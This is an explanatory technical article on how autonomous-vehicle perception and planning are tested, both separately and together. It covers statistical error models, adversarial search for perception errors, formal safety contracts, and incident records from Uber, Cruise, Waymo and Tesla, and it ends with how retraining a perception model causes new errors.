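The two detection numbers are the probability that perception misses an object it detected in the previous frame, and the probability that it misses an object it also missed in the previous frame. Engineers estimate both by counting. Suppose perception detected a car in 9,500 frames and missed it in 500. After the 9,500 detections, it missed the car in the next frame 95 times, or 1 per cent. After the 500 misses, it missed the car again 405 times, or 81 per cent.

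The perception system misses the car in 5 per cent of all frames, but in 81 per cent of frames that follow a miss. The probability that it misses the car in ten given consecutive frames, which last one second, is 0.05 × 0.81⁹, or about 1 in 130. If misses were independent between frames, the probability would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. A planner that copes with single missed frames but not with a one-second gap would therefore look almost perfect if the error model treated frames as independent.

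These probabilities apply only to the time step they were fitted to. The nuScenes labels come twice a second, so using the probabilities ten times a second without adjusting them would make every gap one-fifth as long.

The model also assumes that the chance of missing a car depends only on whether perception missed it in the previous frame. In the example, the probability of missing a car in all 55 frames of an approach is 0.05 × 0.81⁵⁴, or about 6 in 10 million, which is far too low if perception never recognises some unusual cars. Engineers could add such cars to the simulation, but they would first need to know how common those cars are.

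### One planner, three sets of sensors

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted three models of the errors made by Apollo's perception software, one for a front camera alone, one for lidar alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They then ran Apollo's planner with each model in three simulated scenarios, 500 times each. The table gives the share of runs in which the vehicle came within 1 metre of the pedestrian or car.

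| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | All three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A slower car is ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did, but its large position errors kept the planner from predicting the collision. Comparing detection rates would therefore not have revealed the danger. The planner drove more slowly when both hazards were present, which helps explain why the camera model did better in that case than with the pedestrian alone.

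Even with no close approaches in 500 runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent per encounter, at 95 per cent confidence. The camera results are also weak evidence about cameras in general. The team ran Apollo's perception software on data from a different vehicle's sensors, so the three models describe a combination of software and sensors that nobody has built into a vehicle.

The largest omission is that these models only alter existing objects and never add false ones. A planner that made an emergency stop for every phantom car would pass all three scenarios. Developers who tuned a planner on this test alone would also have little reason to limit its caution, because the test contains no false alarms that would make it brake unnecessarily.

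Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the vehicle behaves with it as it would with the real perception software. Checking this properly requires physical tests if the model was fitted to real recordings. As an easier but weaker check, they propose comparing the size and distribution of the model's errors with those of the real software.

### Errors that depend on the whole scene

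Real detectors can report objects that are not there, and their errors often depend on what else is in the scene. A camera detector may report one car twice, at two distances along the same line of sight, or misjudge the heading of a whole row of parked cars. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to reproduce such patterns. The network receives the map, all the true objects and random numbers, and returns a complete list of detections. Different random numbers produce different errors for the same scene. The network also has 128 spare places for adding objects that are not there.

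The team trained versions of EMPERROR to imitate the camera detectors DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR on nuScenes. They measured how closely each version matched its detector's precision at every level of recall. The mismatch was 15 to 32 per cent smaller than with the best of the simpler error models they tried. Without the spare places for invented objects, EMPERROR's mismatch with DETR3D rose from 0.038 to 0.051, nearly as high as the best simpler model's 0.052.

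They then tested a planner trained to imitate human drivers. With BEVFormer's real output, the planned path led to a collision within three seconds in 3.20 per cent of scenes. With EMPERROR's most typical errors, the figure was 3.36 per cent, so EMPERROR imitated BEVFormer's errors closely enough to produce nearly the same collision rate.

Next, the team searched for random numbers that would cause a collision, while keeping each number close to its average. When the numbers stayed within one standard deviation, the collision rate rose from 3.36 to 4.47 per cent. It reached 5.27 per cent within two standard deviations and 6.20 per cent within three, 85 per cent above the original rate. For the other two detectors, the largest increases were 65 and 75 per cent.

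The 85 per cent increase is 2.8 percentage points, and it comes from a deliberate search for the worst case. A scene counts as a collision if the search finds any set of errors that causes one, so the figure does not estimate how often a vehicle would crash. The errors that caused collisions were no larger than DETR3D's real errors, which makes them more plausible. But EMPERROR uses 32 random numbers for each object, and the search limited each number separately. Although the search favoured likely values, these limits still allowed very unlikely combinations. The test was also open-loop, so the planner could not correct its plan in the next frame.

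Even so, the search showed that small errors could make the planner brake suddenly, or accelerate while it was standing in traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the planner had learned a bias towards driving straight ahead, which is common in recorded driving. Developers can investigate this possible bias without knowing how often the errors occur.

### Failures too rare to wait for

A good perception model may cause a crash so rarely that ordinary simulation never produces one. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) give the example of a detector that misses 1 per cent of frames when a crash requires 20 misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing 20 given frames in a row is 10⁻⁴⁰.

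Importance sampling avoids the long wait for rare crashes by simulating with an exaggerated miss rate and correcting for it. If p is the probability of a simulated run under the real error model and q is its probability under the exaggerated one, each run that ends in a crash counts as p/q of a crash. For example, suppose a crash requires three misses in a row, each with a real probability of 0.01. If the simulation raises this probability to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash counts as (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. The estimate is therefore 0.000008/8, or one in a million, which matches the real crash probability of 0.01³.

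The difficulty is choosing which perception errors to exaggerate. Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted an error model to a camera detector on KITTI and used it to test an automatic braking system in the CARLA simulator. The vehicle followed another car at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the car in front braked. Their adaptive method ran ten rounds of 100 simulations. After each round, it used the most dangerous runs to adjust the miss rate at each distance. The miss rate ended up almost unchanged where a miss did no harm, but higher as the cars came close enough that failing to brake would cause a crash. The table compares this method with two simpler ones.

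| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Real miss rate | 0 in 10,000 runs | 0 |
| Miss rate of 50 per cent at every distance | 77 in 100 runs | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Adaptive miss rate | 52 in 100 runs | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The flat 50 per cent rate caused the most crashes, but those runs included many misses that were not needed to cause the crash. The extra misses made the runs so improbable under the real error model that they had almost no weight in the estimate, which was far too low.

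The adaptive estimate is efficient, but its accuracy depends on the error model. This model treats misses in successive frames as independent, which can make the estimate far too low. The method could use an error model in which misses persist, and that would probably change the estimate far more than better sampling would. Innes and Ramamoorthy also note that their model does not simulate detections of objects that aren't there, and that the KITTI labels it uses don't include weather or time of day.

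### Proving a planner safe within limits

Engineers can also set limits on perception's errors, without using probabilities, and prove that the planner is safe whenever perception stays within them. If perception always does, the joined system is safe. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and the limits act as a contract between the two components.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The planner brakes as soon as perception reports a stopped car 60 metres away or less. Under the contract, perception reports every stopped car within 60 metres in every frame and never overestimates its distance by more than 8 metres. At ten frames a second, the vehicle moves 2 metres between frames, so perception processes a frame when the car is between 52 and 50 metres away. The reported distance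 in that frame is at most 60 metres, so the vehicle brakes in time (ignoring reaction time). If the planner braked only at a reported distance of 55 metres or less, the contract could allow an overestimate of only 3 metres.

This proof covers every sequence of errors within the limits, whether or not the errors are independent. That is a considerable advantage over multiplying the miss rates of separate frames, which assumes that the misses are independent.

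Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, used software to derive the limits. They studied an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

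The team divided position and heading into three ranges each, and modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement as a system with 99 states. The software first confirmed that the system was safe with perfect estimates. It then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, found every route to an unsafe state, and worked backwards to rule out the estimates that led there. The result was the weakest assumption, which allows exactly those sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. This assumption had only 7 states with 9 possible estimates and 301 states with 303, and the larger calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

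The resulting limits tolerate harmless errors. If the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing right, it must turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn it left. One of these wrongly places the aircraft near the centre line, but it still has the aircraft pointing right, so the controller turns left and the aircraft remains safe. A standard accuracy test would count that estimate as an error. But if the network reports that the aircraft is near the line and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

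Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network always stays within these limits, because nobody can model the network, the camera and the weather precisely enough. They suggest testing the network against the limits on labelled images, or monitoring its estimates while the aircraft moves. The monitor cannot access the true position, so it must enforce a stricter version of the limits and will sometimes flag harmless estimates.

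### A table in place of the network

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated how likely the same aircraft is to reach an unsafe state. They replaced the camera and TaxiNet with confusion matrices, which count how often the network gives each estimate for each true value. The matrix for heading comes from 11,108 images.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
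|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

A second matrix does the same for position. The PRISM software then follows every possible sequence of estimates, commands and movements and adds up the probabilities of those that end in failure.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. According to the two matrices, the controller will wrongly turn right about 27 per cent of the time, mostly because the network often misclassifies its heading as left. In the model, this turn puts the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. The probability that the controller then turns right again, taking the aircraft past the 35-degree limit, is 3.7 per cent. The probability of failure after two decisions is therefore about 1 per cent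 (0.27 × 0.037). The model is too coarse for this to be a real aircraft's risk, since a single command moves the aircraft from the middle of the taxiway to one side, but the calculation does show which errors matter most.

The team also tested a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, and accuracy on heading rose from 70 to 76 per cent. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it gives up after a set number of rejections in a row. The model treats each new image as independent, so the probability of three rejections in a row is 0.179³, or 0.6 per cent. But if glare on the lens caused the first rejection, the next two images would probably have it too. The confusion matrices have the same weakness, because they don't record how long an error lasts.

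Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but the software could handle only four steps within two hours. They also left out errors that never occurred in the data. The network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.14 per cent. As the team states, all the results assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change.

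### What still depends on the data

An error model fitted to recordings from clear days will produce clear-day errors, even if the simulator's weather is set to fog. It will also produce errors for situations that the recordings hardly contain, such as accelerating towards a car that perception has lost, and the simulator's output won't show that these errors are poorly supported by data. The model applies to only one trained version of the perception network, so engineers must refit it whenever they retrain perception.

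A contract that limits perception errors lets engineers verify the planner separately from the network. The proof about the planner does not refer to the network, so it remains valid after the network is retrained, as long as the planner and the vehicle stay the same. Engineers have to repeat only the check that perception stays within the limits, which needs as much data as any other perception test.

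Engineers can also look for errors that a planner cannot tolerate without first estimating how often they occur. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) did this for two planners in five simulated scenarios in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They first tuned the system until 100 random draws from an error model caused no collision in any scenario. Then they hid each nearby car in turn to find which ones mattered, and narrowed down the period for which a car had to be hidden to cause a crash. Finally, they made random changes to the errors, keeping only the changes that improved the perception score and still resulted in a crash.

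In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection among 390, together with position errors averaging 6 centimetres and heading errors of about 2 degrees, was enough to make the planner fail. The nuScenes detection score for this sequence was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the errors the search found scored better than 99 per cent of a real detector's output. Following another car was much safer, and the best-scoring failure there involved missing 31 per cent of detections.

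Slight random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash, so each failure happens only within a small region of the possible errors. Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of these regions, so they could not show that it was small enough to ignore. But the left-turn crash shows a fault in how that planner handles small errors, however rare they are. Its developers can correct the fault, rerun the same sequence, and search their perception recordings for similar errors.

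## What does testing the whole system find that separate tests miss?

A test of the whole system runs the real perception software and planner together. The planner receives perception's errors in the order and with the delays that the software produces, so engineers don't need a perception error model to imitate them. The hard part becomes producing sensor data that changes as the vehicle moves and still resembles what the sensors would record on the road.

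### Simulated sensors

In a closed-loop simulation test, a sensor simulator calculates what each camera and lidar would record from the vehicle's current position. CARLA and similar programs draw their streets from hand-built 3D models. Newer simulators use neural networks to reconstruct a street from a recorded drive, so engineers can replay the drive at a different speed or add a pedestrian. Generative simulators produce street scenes that nobody recorded.

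A hand-built town contains only the vehicles, people and weather that someone has modelled. A reconstructed street is most reliable close to the path of the vehicle that recorded it. If the simulated vehicle swerves 3 metres off that path, its camera may face surfaces that the original camera never recorded, and the network has to infer what they look like. A generative simulator's training data may have the same gaps as the perception model's. If that data included very few overturned lorries, the simulator may draw one that looks much like an ordinary lorry, which the perception model then detects easily.

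When engineers compare a perception model's errors on real recordings and on simulated copies of them, they need to check which frames it misses as well as how many. Suppose the model misses a pedestrian in 50 of 1,000 real frames and in 50 of the 1,000 copies, but only three of those frames are the same. Chance alone would produce 2.5 matches on average (50 × 50/1,000), so the simulator reproduces the miss rate but not the causes of the misses. A planner tested in this simulator would encounter a realistic number of errors, but mostly in different situations from those where they occur on real recordings. The comparison also requires a real recording, which engineers rarely have for the dangerous scenes they most want to simulate.

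### Real sensors

On a closed course, engineers drive the real vehicle towards dummies and other cars. The sensors, brakes and delays are all real, but the scenes vary little. A hundred runs against one dummy show only how the perception model handles that dummy, perhaps in a single week of sunny weather.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software runs while a person drives the vehicle. It processes live sensor data and plans a path but does not control the vehicle. Engineers then examine where its plan differed from what the driver did. The data can come from customers' everyday journeys, which are far more varied than any test course. However, silent running is only an open-loop test of the planner, because the driver's actions determine what the sensors record next.

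In supervised road driving, the software controls the car while a trained person watches. This closes the loop with real traffic, but the supervisor takes over when a situation becomes dangerous, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened next. Rare situations also come up no more often than they do in ordinary driving.

Uber was testing in this way in Tempe, Arizona, when one of its vehicles killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Its fleet had already driven the same route about 50,000 times, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's records listed no earlier case of a test vehicle hitting a pedestrian. Even if every trip had been alike, 50,000 trips without such a collision would show only that the rate for vehicles with a supervisor on board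 was below about one in 17,000 trips, at 95 per cent confidence.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The table summarizes the NTSB's reconstruction of how the software classified her and predicted her path.

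| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the SUV's lane |
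| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The changing labels led to wrong predictions because of two design rules. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, including those that would have shown the woman was walking across the road. The software also assigned each object a goal based on its class. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and treated an object of unknown class ("other") as stationary.

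A perception test on this scene would have caught the wrong classification, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The software could have passed a test that checked only whether perception had found an object in the right place. Testing the planner with correct labels might also have missed the fault. The software was not designed to assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed if the classification stayed the same. An error model like that of Piazzoni and colleagues would also have missed the problem, because it alters whether and where perception detects an object but not the object's class.

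The prediction was wrong because the labels were unstable and a rule discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. A test with both parts running could have exposed this if it had included a person walking a bicycle across the road. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them to expect this. Engineers could also have found the rule by reviewing the design and asking what would happen if a label kept changing.

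#### The delay before braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. Engineers had therefore designed part of the vehicle's response around perception's errors. After that second, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the system was designed only to give an alert and slow the vehicle gradually. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

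The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of each fault's effect. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was nearly 50 metres away. The system limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and jerk to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction then would have left enough room. At 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained. Braking immediately at the full 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, but with the jerk limit it would still have been about 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference. Uber later removed the delay and raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed.

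Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Each system could work alone, but with Volvo's switched off, the vehicle had one less layer of protection.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The software's faults explain why the vehicle needed her help. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

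The results of two simulations after the crash depended heavily on assumptions about perception. Volvo simulated its emergency braking with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, but Volvo assumed ideal sensors. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that it classified her correctly from about 88 metres away and braked in time. Uber had been changing the software in response to this crash, so the result is reasonable evidence that the changes addressed it, but weak evidence of how the software would handle any other crossing.

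### Robotaxi recalls

A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update. The company writes the report itself and often describes the fault in enough detail to locate it.

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's November 2023 recall report, the software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her forward. Pulling over is a sensible response to many side collisions, so a planner might have passed a separate test that gave it the correct collision type.

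#### Four conditions and a pole

In May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision: the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, with no hard edge on the map between it and the driving surface; perception had given it a low damage score; the vehicle's intended path ran through it; and no other object nearby would have made the vehicle steer away.

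Perception had therefore detected the pole but given it the wrong damage score. AP does not measure damage scores, so a detector with this fault could still do well on a standard test. A perception test that included the score could have caught the fault. If each of the four conditions held independently in one pole encounter in 20, all four would occur together in only one in 160,000. They are unlikely to be independent, though, because a vehicle pulling over in an alley moves close to poles that it would normally pass.

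*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a commentary, draws attention to this combination of circumstances. It suggests that the vehicle could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and asks how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Testing the whole system reveals a fault like this only if the test includes the right combination. Waymo updated the software and the map on all 672 affected vehicles by 6 June 2024.

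#### Correct detection, wrong response

An earlier Waymo recall involved a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software could wrongly predict how a vehicle towed in this way would move. In December 2023, a robotaxi hit the pickup, and another hit it several minutes later. Nobody was injured. The second collision shows that a software fault, unlike one driver's mistake, may make every vehicle with the same software fail in the same way. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) states that the company had updated its entire fleet by 12 January 2024.

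A change to one component can also activate a weakness in another. Waymo describes an example in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its vehicles already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' intentions. Some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Measuring the new prediction method's average accuracy might not have revealed the problem, and neither would testing the old feature with the old predictions.

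Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, and reported 12 police citations and no collisions. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents under review occurred after the remedy date. The regulator has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

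In April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The detection would have passed a perception test. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes an interim remedy in which Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the ODD but did not change how the vehicles respond to floodwater they detect. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May 2026.

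In another failure, a crash on 8 May 2026, a Waymo vehicle stopped at an officer's signal but did not stay stopped after something temporarily hid the officer, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which draws on the company's filing. A frame-by-frame test would rightly expect no officer in the frames where nobody could see one, but the vehicle still needed to remember the instruction. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November 2026, two weeks before it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

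#### Construction zones

Some records do not show whether perception or planning failed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that in six events in Phoenix in April 2026, its vehicles did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. A perception test with enough of these signs could have found that failure. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo attributes these events to the software giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning fault and the second a perception fault.

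Waymo updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priority of hazards and reduced speed when a vehicle might be in such a zone. But between 1 October and 9 November, its vehicles were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents, according to TecnoAndroid. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's vehicle regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the United States and filed a new recall on 19 November. The recall affected 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In late November, the company was still working on the remedy. The new incidents show that the June update had not made the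 vehicles safe enough around closures for Waymo to continue driving on freeways, though they don't prove that the same fault returned.

### Tesla in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. Its degradation detection system is meant to recognise when conditions such as glare or airborne dust have impaired the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating this system in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility.

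NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine incidents, including one death. The agency found additional crashes in which FSD either did not detect that visibility was impaired or warned the driver too late to react. In each of those crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A perception test in glare or dust could reveal the missed vehicles, but not whether the driver received a useful warning, which depends on both the software and how quickly a person can respond. At 65 mph, a vehicle travels about 29 metres per second, so a warning one second before impact could count as a correct detection of impaired visibility and still leave the driver almost no time to brake. If the degradation detector relies on the same camera images as the rest of perception, a single problem may disable both.

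Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024. According to the company's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that it covers 3.2 million vehicles. The upgrade is the latest step in the published record and does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

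### From incidents to failure rates

These records are a selected sample. NHTSA opened its original school-bus investigation after a media report of a single incident, so a similar event without a camera nearby might never have reached the regulator. In the Tesla investigation, limits in the company's data and labelling may have caused under-reporting. Cruise initially omitted from its report to NHTSA that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Companies also decide much of what they explain in their recall reports, including how precisely they describe a cause.

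Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate without the number of opportunities to fail. The 12 school-bus citations would mean a rate of about one in 400 if they came from 5,000 encounters with stopped buses, but about one in 42,000 if they came from 500,000. For the same reason, a list of recalls cannot confirm or refute Waymo's claim that its vehicles cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do.

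Dividing a joint failure between components is harder still. Changing the damage score, the map or the planned path could have prevented the pole collision. Counting the crash against each component would record three failures, while attributing it to perception alone would omit the contributions of the map and planner. Engineers can use the incident to design a test of that combination, but to estimate the risk they need separate data on how often each condition occurs and how often the conditions occur together.

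## What must be tested again after the perception model is retrained?

When a perception model misses something, such as ramp closure signs, its developers usually add more examples to the training data and retrain the model. The new version needs its own test results, because retraining can change how the model handles any input, including scenes without a ramp. But engineers can still use some of their earlier evidence.

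### How new data changes old answers

Retraining a neural network to recognize the new ramp signs can also change how it recognizes other objects, because training adjusts one shared set of weights to reduce the average error over all the examples. In a planner, by contrast, a programmer can add a rule about ramp signs and leave the other rules as they were.

Suppose a simple detector reports a person whenever an object is taller than 1.4 metres. It misses wheelchair users, who are about 1.3 metres tall when seated. Developers add examples of wheelchair users to the training data, and retraining lowers the limit to 1.2 metres. The detector now finds them but also reports 1.25-metre litter bins as people. A real network uses many more features and can often learn to tell the two apart, but only if its training data includes enough of both.

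Sculley, Holt and colleagues call this effect "entanglement" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle applies to changes in learning settings and data selection as well as in the data. The paper draws on experience with systems at Google and doesn't measure the effect.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Positive-Congruent Training* for networks that classify photographs. They call a test image a negative flip if the old model classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the reverse happens. In one experiment, they trained an old model on half of the ImageNet training images for each class and a new model on all of them. The table converts their percentages into numbers of images, based on the 50,000 in the test set.

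| | Share of test images | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Old model wrong | 28.58% | 14,290 |
| New model wrong | 23.65% | 11,825 |
| Positive flips | 8.91% | 4,455 |
| Negative flips | 3.98% | 1,990 |

Doubling the training data introduced about 45 new errors for every 100 it corrected. About one in six of the new model's errors were on images the old model had classified correctly.

Some flips happen even without new data, because the same training data and network design can produce different models. When Yan and colleagues trained the same design twice on the same images, the two models had error rates of 30.24 and 30.29 per cent, but 6.44 per cent of the test images were negative flips, which the first model classified correctly and the second did not. Starting from the old model's weights did not eliminate the problem. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*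 also reports a high rate of negative flips when developers fine-tune a pretrained model on old and new data together.

Adding a class can cause flips too. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) replaced a network trained on 500 ImageNet classes with a larger one trained on 1,000. Error on the original classes fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent, but 6.14 per cent of the images in those classes were negative flips, which the old network had classified correctly and the new one got wrong. When the new network was the same size as the old one, error on those classes rose to 28.40 per cent. A team that adds an "animal" class to a detector should therefore retest it on pedestrians and cyclists.

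Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, especially on images the old model had classified correctly. In the experiment with doubled data, this reduced negative flips from 3.98 to 2.85 per cent but raised the new model's overall error from 23.65 to 24.77 per cent. On 50,000 test images, that means about 565 fewer new errors but 560 more errors in total. The best method that Ricci and colleagues tested reduced negative flips from 6.14 to 3.49 per cent and also lowered the error on the original classes.

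These rates come from photographs of everyday objects and do not carry over to driving, where a flip in a single frame is usually harmless. But they show that a model with a better average score can still make many new errors.

It is also hard to predict negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty was relatively high on these cases, but not high enough to separate them clearly from other images. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that worked best across six language model updates. Retesting only the cases where the old model was unsure would therefore miss some of the new errors. An update can also leave an answer correct but make it easier to overturn with a small change to the input, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial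 Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out.

### When a better model makes the vehicle worse

A planner may depend on the old model's errors. Suppose the old perception model reports every stopped car as 3 metres closer than it is. The engineers notice that the vehicle stops too early, so they tune the planner to stop at a reported distance of 1 metre, which leaves a true gap of 4 metres. If the retrained model reports distance correctly, the vehicle will leave a gap of only 1 metre. Sculley and colleagues warn more generally that a system tuned to a miscalibrated input can perform worse when someone silently corrects that input.

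Retuning the next component does not always help. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a system that finds cars with two cameras. One network measures how far each point shifts between the left and right images, software converts the shift into distance, and a detector looks for cars in the resulting 3D points. When the team replaced the first network with one that had a lower average error in the shift (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detector to match, the average precision for cars on KITTI fell from 39.91 to 38.75 per cent.

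The new network was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. Distance is a constant divided by the shift in pixels, so the same error in the shift causes a larger error in distance when the car is farther away. If the constant is 400, a car 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels, and measuring 39 instead changes its estimated distance by about 0.3 metres. A car 50 metres away shifts by 8 pixels, and measuring 7 instead changes the estimate by about 7 metres.

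Pedestrian detection within 20 metres also got worse with one of the two detectors tested, falling from 34.42 to 27.64 per cent, even though the new network was better at that range. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy examples of distant pedestrians were interfering with the detector's training. When they removed those examples, the new network gave the better result, with 34.20 per cent against 30.53 for the old one.

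The same can happen when a vehicle combines two sensor channels. Suppose the old camera model misses 200 of 10,000 objects, and the lidar model also misses 10 of those 200. A retrained camera model misses only 100, but the lidar model also misses 20 of those. The number of objects missed by both channels has doubled, even though the camera model misses half as many as before.

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result. The researchers trained a perception model twice on the same data, from different random starting weights, and the two versions scored almost the same at mapping the surroundings (0.593 and 0.586). In CARLA, a planner trained with the first version had a driving score of 98.58, but the same planner scored only 34.91 with the second version. Retraining the planner raised the score to 99.12.

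This planner received the perception model's internal features instead of an object list, and the meanings of those features can change each time the model is trained. A distance of 20 metres in an object list means the same thing whichever model reports it, so a drop this large is less likely with an object list. The team also tested only one traffic situation, a right turn into dense traffic.

### A sequence of tests

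Before testing, engineers need to identify what has changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change, and advises against releasing an update just because its average benchmark score improved. If the developers also moved a camera or changed the tracker, more of the old evidence will be out of date. The sequence in this section assumes that only the perception model's weights have changed.

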